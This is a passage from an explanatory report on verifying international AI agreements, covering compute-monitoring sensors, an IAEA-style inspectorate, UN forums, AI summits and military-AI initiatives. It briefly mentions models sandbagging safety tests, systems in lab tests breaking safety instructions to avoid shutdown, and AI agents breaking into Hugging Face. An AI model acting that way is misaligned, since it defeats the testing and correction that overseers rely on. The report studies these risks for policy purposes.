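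These results are impressive, but the test was very small, with one chip and a model far smaller than any frontier system. Kimpson did not test an opponent who studies the detector and adapts to it. The check also fails without warning if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what normal work looks like. Kimpson had one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run would trigger thousands at once, but nobody has shown that this works on a real cluster.

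### Test results and deployed systems

An agreement might instead require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The evidence would be test scores, which rivals are unlikely to accept from each other. The neutral data centre could run these tests too. One state would supply a secret model, the other would supply secret tests, and both would see only the result. Friendly governments that test models jointly have to share the questions, a difficulty this arrangement would avoid.

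The score would still not reflect dangers that the tests don't cover. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem. The developer could also improve the model the week after the test.

American companies are starting to accept weaker outside checks. In September 2026 six of them signed a White House accord that calls for independent auditors, and they have since promised to hire one by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, has no detailed testing standards and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may find real problems, but Beijing would not accept the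 auditor's report as proof.

For systems already in use, inspectors would want to know that a data centre is running the approved model rather than a more dangerous one. Some leading chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running, without revealing the data they are processing. Inspectors could compare that statement with the commitment for the approved model. This method misses open-weight models on private computers, and it works badly for weapons. An army can change a drone's software minutes after an inspector leaves, and few armies would let an inspector near the drone. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more verifiable after five years of serious effort.

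### What works now and what needs research

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. States could use these three human layers almost immediately. If each layer independently had a 40 percent chance of catching a given violation, the human layers together would have a 78 percent chance of catching it, and all six layers would have a 95 percent chance.

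Assuming the layers are independent is optimistic, especially for those that rely on people. If a state's engineers are loyal or frightened, the whistleblower programme and the interviews could both fail. Pasechnik defected more than 15 years after the Soviet programme began.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to factories and data centres | Ready, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Visits take many staff and are not continuous |
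| Satellite images | Ready for sites above about 10 MW | They miss small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Ready | Nobody knows how much they would miss |
| Power sensors | Prototype on one chip | Untested against an expert cheat at full scale |
| Devices that tap traffic between chips | Designs, not a working system at scale | Engineers must show that the devices leak nothing |
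| Security features in chips | Partly available | Rivals cannot fully inspect a finished chip |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | It has to keep out the world's best hackers |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes a top level of assurance that combines surprise visits, continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to check their contents, but cites a judgement that this level is not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues think that verification devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused effort to build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute but probably could after five years of serious work. This forecast comes from people who want the work to happen, and no government has publicly tried to build the whole system.

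### An inspectorate for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its staff compare a state's records with what they find on site, seal containers, watch through cameras and take dust samples that can contain traces of undeclared work. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need a similar body. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the agency's methods offers for AI.

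An AI inspectorate would keep the register of chips, install sensors in large data centres, visit at short notice and report any discrepancies. Nuclear accounting methods should carry over fairly well because chips, like uranium, come from few places and can be counted. Dust sampling would not work for AI, since a training run leaves no residue for inspectors to find years later. Inspectors also can't secure a trained model by locking it up, as they can with uranium, because the owner may have copied it.

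The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China let it into only some civilian sites, and it has no power over their arsenals. An AI inspectorate would have to start with those two countries and inspect the technology they care about most. The INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers inspected each other directly, may be a better model for the core of an agreement, with an international agency inspecting other countries.

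Other states would want something in return. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests a body with worldwide representation that gives permanent seats or extra votes to the leading AI countries. The IAEA's board is somewhat similar, with some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could reasonably ask for seats in exchange for access to their factories, though China would resist a seat for Taiwan. A country that both sides trusted could host the neutral data centre. States that only buy AI would accept inspections of their own data centres in the hope of a safer world, but would gain little influence.

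### A verified halt

The most detailed plan for stopping frontier development is the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, and each could run its own checks on the other.

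The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Under the assumptions above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone cheating with one small cluster would make little progress. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

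These limits are much stricter than the one in the worked example. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would ban a repeat of that training run. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at 10^27 operations. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips for 90 days and less than half a megawatt of power. Satellites would not find a run that small, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips. The draft therefore depends on finding nearly every existing chip.

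It also bans some research. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, in three years a training run of 10^24 operations would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 today, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is possible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them. That may be true of today's frontier research. But an idea can fit on one sheet of paper, which inspectors could easily miss, and the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its secrets even though it had tens of thousands of employees.

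### Would it hold?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, because no instrument shows in advance that a system will do harm. Kimpson's probe partly answers this objection because it uses a physical measurement to distinguish banned activity from permitted activity, but it detects only training, not whether a model is dangerous. An agreement that limits the amount of computing can use such a device, while one that bans "dangerous" models would still depend on test results and arguments about what they mean.

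Hidden chips are a more serious gap. A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for about 30 runs like the one in the worked example, or about 3,000 at MIRI's limit. Most of those chips are probably scattered among small owners doing ordinary work. A state would have trouble secretly gathering the 32,000 needed for the larger run, but could easily gather the 320 needed for a run at MIRI's limit. At present, states could therefore check a high limit on training reasonably well, but checking a very low one would require large investments in finding chips and a lot of intelligence work.

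Harack and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Good sensors and a neutral data centre would limit what inspectors learn, much as the factory sensor did under the INF Treaty, but some information would still get out. Even from a plain count of chips and their locations, a rival could learn how much computing power a country has and where to aim in a war. Harack and colleagues suggest looking into monitored data centres in containers, which an army could move to secret locations. It would be simpler to leave small military sites out of the agreement and accept that some cheating could happen there, as American negotiators did in 1987.

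The draft agreement would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. Their reply is strong only if superintelligence is near and a halt would prevent it.

Once inspectors catch a violation, other states still have to respond. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow countries to go further and disrupt a dangerous AI project. That might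 work against a small state, but against the United States or China it could mean attacking a nuclear power, so the threat isn't very believable.

The more realistic penalty is that the other side stops complying too. If inspectors discover a 90-day training run on day 20 and the rival restarts its own programme at once, the cheating state has gained about three weeks. If they discover it after the model is finished, the gain could be much larger, particularly if the model can speed up the next round of research. Early detection therefore removes much of the gain from cheating, as a punishment would, and monitoring that detects a violation within days is far more useful than an annual inspection.

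None of this helps if governments don't want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, for nuclear weapons, both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will, which Scher and colleagues admit does not exist yet. But governments' willingness depends partly on what they think they can check. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles made more treaties possible late in the Cold War. Before either agrees to any limits, Washington and Beijing could each test sensors at one civilian data centre, with engineers from the other country trying to fool the sensors.

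## United Nations forums open to every state

A limit on AI that the United States and China could verify would still depend on help from the countries that make chips or host data centres. Almost all of these countries belong to the United Nations. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), that set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss how to respond.

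The UN General Assembly's records show that states adopted the resolution without a vote. They had also adopted two earlier AI resolutions without a vote in 2024. The United States wrote one, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China wrote the other, on helping poorer countries to use AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's text.

The table compares the two new bodies with the older ones that also deal with AI.

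| Body | Task | Who sits on it | How it decides | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Summarise research on AI every year | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Broad consensus among the experts | Nothing, and it may not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss cooperation for up to two days a year | Governments, companies, researchers and civic groups | It takes no votes; two Co-Chairs write a summary | Nothing |
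| General Assembly | Debate any subject in the UN Charter | All 193 members, with one vote each | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Very little outside the UN's own affairs |
| Security Council | Maintain international peace and security | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes in favour and no veto | It can bind every UN member |

### The Scientific Panel

An open call for the Panel drew more than 2,600 candidates. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. The resolution excluded UN staff and allowed no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer. The United States and China have two members each and Russia has one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

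The United States had let the founding resolution pass, but in February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's members, arguing that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that Ukraine was worried about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

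The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It finds that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

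The report also describes how few countries have influence over AI. Companies produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries have the remaining 10 percent. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

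The Panel says it does not know how much AI increases the risk that a non-state group will deliberately start a pandemic, or whether existing AI rules are effective. It counted more than 40 types of rules and other governance instruments, and found that people rarely measure their effects.

### How shared evidence can build trust

Chinese officials have reason to discount an American company's warning about AI, because a Chinese pause would help the company. Suppose they think a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and they expect the company to warn of it 90 percent of the time if it is real and 70 percent if it isn't. The company's warning should raise their estimate only to about 24 percent. If they expect a panel that includes Chinese scientists to give the same warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent if it isn't, the panel's warning should raise their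 estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

American officials can read the same report, and each side knows the other has it. This shared knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where each government has to know that the other is worried too, but it doesn't show that a worried rival would keep an agreement.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, scientists write the full reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that each sentence still matches the evidence. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to deny later. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a finding that people were changing the climate, but the delegates eventually accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence".

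Approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut several charts showing emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary, partly because they feared rivals would use the charts in climate negotiations. A full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The AI Panel's members approve their own report, and no member has to agree with every point. Governments cannot delete findings they dislike, but they have not accepted them either. A compromise would be to let the scientists publish quickly and then ask governments to endorse a single page of their findings. Even with that endorsement, action would not be guaranteed. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped produce a climate treaty two years later, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

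Shared evidence builds trust only if both sides think its authors are independent. Jason Tucker and four colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the preliminary report does not establish that they are. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and update their disclosures, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish them. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for much of the Panel's work. The report also assumes that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for dangers of this kind. The US government objects to the UN's role, so its officials could dismiss the report as an argument for the UN, even where the science is sound.

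### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to give first priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* reports that more than 500 submissions supported continuing the process. The submissions are not a representative sample of world opinion, because people who thought the consultation was a waste of time probably didn't write.

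Attendance figures for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance vary. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. By CADE's count, about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

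The governments wanted different things from the meeting:

- The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
- The European Union wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.
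- China, which favours a central role for the UN, was part of a joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in that statement.
- Developing countries mainly wanted access to the technology and the means to set their own conditions for using it.

Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law", as did Australia and the EU, while Japan's statement left out human rights. Rich and poor countries therefore did not divide neatly on the issue. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access is the one common theme that could produce real commitments, and the statements contain very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace.

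Capacity and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. The Panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken by at least seven million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An Ethiopian testing institute would catch that mistake, which testers in California are unlikely to notice. The two goals can also conflict. If every country built its own large data centre, inspectors checking compliance with a limit on training would have many more sites to visit.

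The Dialogue did not produce a declaration or any promises. Its Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

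1. AI has great promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills between countries call for investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights need protection, especially those of children.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

Loss of control isn't on this list, although safe AI was one of the meeting's four themes and the Panel had presented its warning there. A government could accept all four points without changing how any frontier developer works.

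### New York, May 2027

South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This Dialogue has a harder task than the first. Under the resolution, its Co-Chairs are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". They will start from a summary that records continuing disagreement among governments about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Panel is due to publish its first full report in 2027 and has begun to issue shorter briefs on single subjects.

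Any common understandings will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital policy that led to both bodies. The Assembly can decide at that review whether the two bodies continue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution names no Dialogue after the one in New York.

The Co-Chairs would probably do best to choose something narrow, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents and a contact in every government. Australia would have benefited from both, since its officials took more than a day to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. Neither would require the United States to accept a new regulator.

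### Military AI

The Panel and the Dialogue may not deal with military AI. This exclusion widened over successive drafts. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The third draft excluded military AI from the resolution, and the fourth, of 17 July 2025, extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The final text kept that wording.

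The Panel can therefore study whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army do the same. It can describe how criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, but not how a military cyber unit might use the same model against a power grid. It also can't assess AI in nuclear command systems, where a mistake could kill the most people. The exclusion may have been necessary for general agreement, since many armed forces would have resisted scientific scrutiny. But it leaves the Panel unable to help much with the suspicion that most divides Washington and Beijing.

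The General Assembly takes up military AI separately. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked states for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later, more than 110 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia opposed it, although the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may not want 193 governments to interpret a principle, even one they accept among themselves.

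Guterres had asked states to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and he renewed his call for controls when he opened the Dialogue in Geneva, which formally excluded the subject. The main negotiations take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The Assembly does not require consensus, but a treaty it adopted would bind only the states that joined.

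### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council can deal with military AI and can bind states that object. It first discussed AI in July 2023, when Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed it. In September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. Governments can learn from such briefings what developers fear, but the Council has to adopt a resolution to create obligations.

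The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution. Any one of them could block a plan to inspect every large data centre, even if the other 14 members voted for it. Russia, for example, could block a plan that the United States and China had written together. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of any veto, which embarrasses the state that cast the veto but doesn't overturn it.

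The Security Council works better when a rule restrains others and its permanent members give up nothing they want to keep. In 2004, for example, it unanimously required every state to outlaw helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to criminalize stealing a frontier model's weights or helping a terrorist group use AI to build a biological weapon. This would fit Scott Bessent's aim of keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors. Enforcement would be uneven, as it has been for the 2004 resolution, because some governments lack the staff to write such laws or the police to apply them.

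Negotiators have also found a way to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. In 2015 the Council endorsed an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and lifted its sanctions on the country. If another party to the agreement reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though China and Russia disputed their right to do so. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to cut off a violator's chip supplies. The United States and China would probably accept such a clause for other countries long before they accepted it for themselves.

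### Is it worth including everyone?

AI will affect states without frontier developers whether or not anyone consults them. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Besides fairness, there are practical reasons to include them. Malaysia, for example, could refuse to let inspectors into a data centre that a Chinese company rents, and would be more likely to cooperate with rules it had helped to write. Other states could also see a rule written only by Washington and Beijing as an attempt to protect the two countries' lead.

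But a forum that needs nearly everyone's agreement is slow and tends to settle for what the most reluctant member will accept. The Panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second. The UN also isn't quite universal, since Taiwan, with its chip factories, is not a member.

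The more serious objection is that the most important states can ignore the result. In 1996 India was able to block a treaty banning all nuclear tests because the conference negotiating it worked by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty still isn't in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have only signed it. Yet neither country announced another nuclear test explosion for nearly three decades after signing. The treaty may have helped by making a test look like a breach of a worldwide norm, although both countries had already learned much of what they needed from earlier tests.

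Participants in the same discussion doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports their view. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and other governments then won stronger promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, and almost every state has since joined. If the United States and China bring a draft on AI to the General Assembly, developing countries will probably ask for computing power and help with testing in return for their support.

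## Summits, institutes and groupings of some states

Getting 193 UN members to agree takes a long time, so since 2023 governments have also worked on AI in smaller groups. Some include only allies, a few include rivals, and China has founded one.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only big developer to have given British testers anything close to pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given such access by the end of 2024, but they were not obliged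 to continue.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds for severe AI risks by the next summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, later 20, made a more concrete promise to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. By March 2025 the testing organisation METR had found such policies from 12 of the 20. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, had not published one. The next summit produced no thresholds, so the governments did worse than the companies at keeping their promise.

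The AI Action Summit took place in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain, by contrast, objected that the text did too little about national security and was vague about global governance. The main practical result was a foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million.

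India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives the total as 88 countries, apparently by adding the two figures. Others signed within days, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU.

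The United States and Britain both signed this time. China signed too, although Time described it as all but absent from the summit. Signing was easy because the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism (2026)* describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The shift happened partly because each host wanted something for its own economy, and Time compares both the Paris and New Delhi summits to trade fairs. The series also grew from 28 countries to 89, and most of the newcomers worried more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. The original agenda also lost its strongest supporter apart from Britain when the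 US government changed.

### Have the 2026 incidents brought safety back?

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swiss minister Albert Rosti had announced both at a UN-backed conference in Geneva, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). That conference opened a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A month after the break-in, the Swiss government kept both priorities and chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

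The Hugging Face incident had not changed the plans for the summit by August. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only in September, and the Swiss still have time to react to it. They have appointed the scientist Fabiola Gianotti to prepare the summit. She used to run CERN, the European physics laboratory where researchers from rival countries have worked together since the Cold War.

Rosti wants the summit to create stable processes for discussing AI governance. The series has no permanent secretariat, and each host can drop what the previous one started, as Paris did with the thresholds from Seoul. Switzerland could start a public list of past promises and who has kept them, then pass it to the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). This would cost very little and would put pressure on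 any company that had published nothing since 2024 to explain why.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley signatories also asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its staff. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

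More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide what goes in, so governments can't remove a finding they dislike. Governments also can't remove findings from the UN Scientific Panel's newer report, which covers risks in less technical detail.

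The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, and on international coordination it mostly describes what exists. It treats the EU's code of practice for large models, China's safety framework and the G7's reporting system as signs that approaches to testing, transparency and incident reporting are becoming more standardised, though it finds that most risk management is still voluntary. If it is right about standardisation, governments that refuse to sign the same document may still ask companies for similar things, which would make a later agreement easier to write.

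The United States backed the first edition but not the second. American officials can still use the findings, but Chinese negotiators can no longer cite US backing for them.

### The network of institutes

Ten governments agreed in Seoul to connect their new AI safety institutes, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They run joint tests and write guidance on how to measure what a model can do.

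The word "safety" has since disappeared from several names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name presumably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. It also describes the work fairly accurately, because the network measures models but cannot make anyone fix them.

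China is not a member of the network. When the network began, China had no single institute that could have joined, and the members were in any case American partners. In February 2025, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab and presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is more a coalition than a government laboratory, so network members might not know whom a Chinese delegate represented.

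Adding China to the network would also limit what members could discuss. Britain and the United States can show each other how a model helped with a cyberattack, but neither would show China. A reasonable compromise would be to leave the membership as it is and invite Chinese experts to comment on the network's published guidance, which Chinese testers can already use without permission.

### The G7 and the Council of Europe

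Japan started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, while it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. By October the members had agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and standards body for mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire that asks companies how they identify risks and protect their models. The OECD publishes the replies.

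Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. The answers are easy to compare because everyone gets the same questions. But nobody checks whether the answers are true, and a company that would give an embarrassing answer can choose not to take part. More than 50 countries have joined a "friends group" that supports the process, though they can't vote on the code.

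The Council of Europe went further and wrote a treaty. The Council has 46 member states, is separate from the EU and deals mainly with human rights. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and requires governments to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. A signature alone doesn't bind a state. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and by late 2025 no signatory had ratified it.

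Even in force, the treaty would do little about the dangers that most worry frontier developers. It excludes national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes most research on unreleased systems and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies. The treaty could help a citizen wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm, but not a government worried about a rival's secret training run.

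### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of meetings called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The meetings cover military AI, which the UN's Panel and Dialogue have to leave out.

| Meeting | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
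| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action, with 20 principles | 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The A Coruña principles were mild. They included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. They asked states to share information only where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their opponents. That dilemma applies more to binding limits on weapons than to these principles, which nobody could enforce. Strained relations between Washington and Europe probably explain some of the missing signatures.

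Nine months later in Shenzhen, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. If his account is right, the two governments were willing to agree with each other on something close to what both had refused to sign in a group of 85 countries.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in The Hague in 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, promising to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out. China and Russia have not joined, so the declaration is mainly useful for getting US partners to work in similar ways.

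### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. TechInformed reported that Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn and called for AI to be a "public good for the international community". Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty.

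The organisation's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented it as an answer to the global South. Many developing countries want help with AI more than rules for it, and neither the institutes' network nor the G7 offers them much help.

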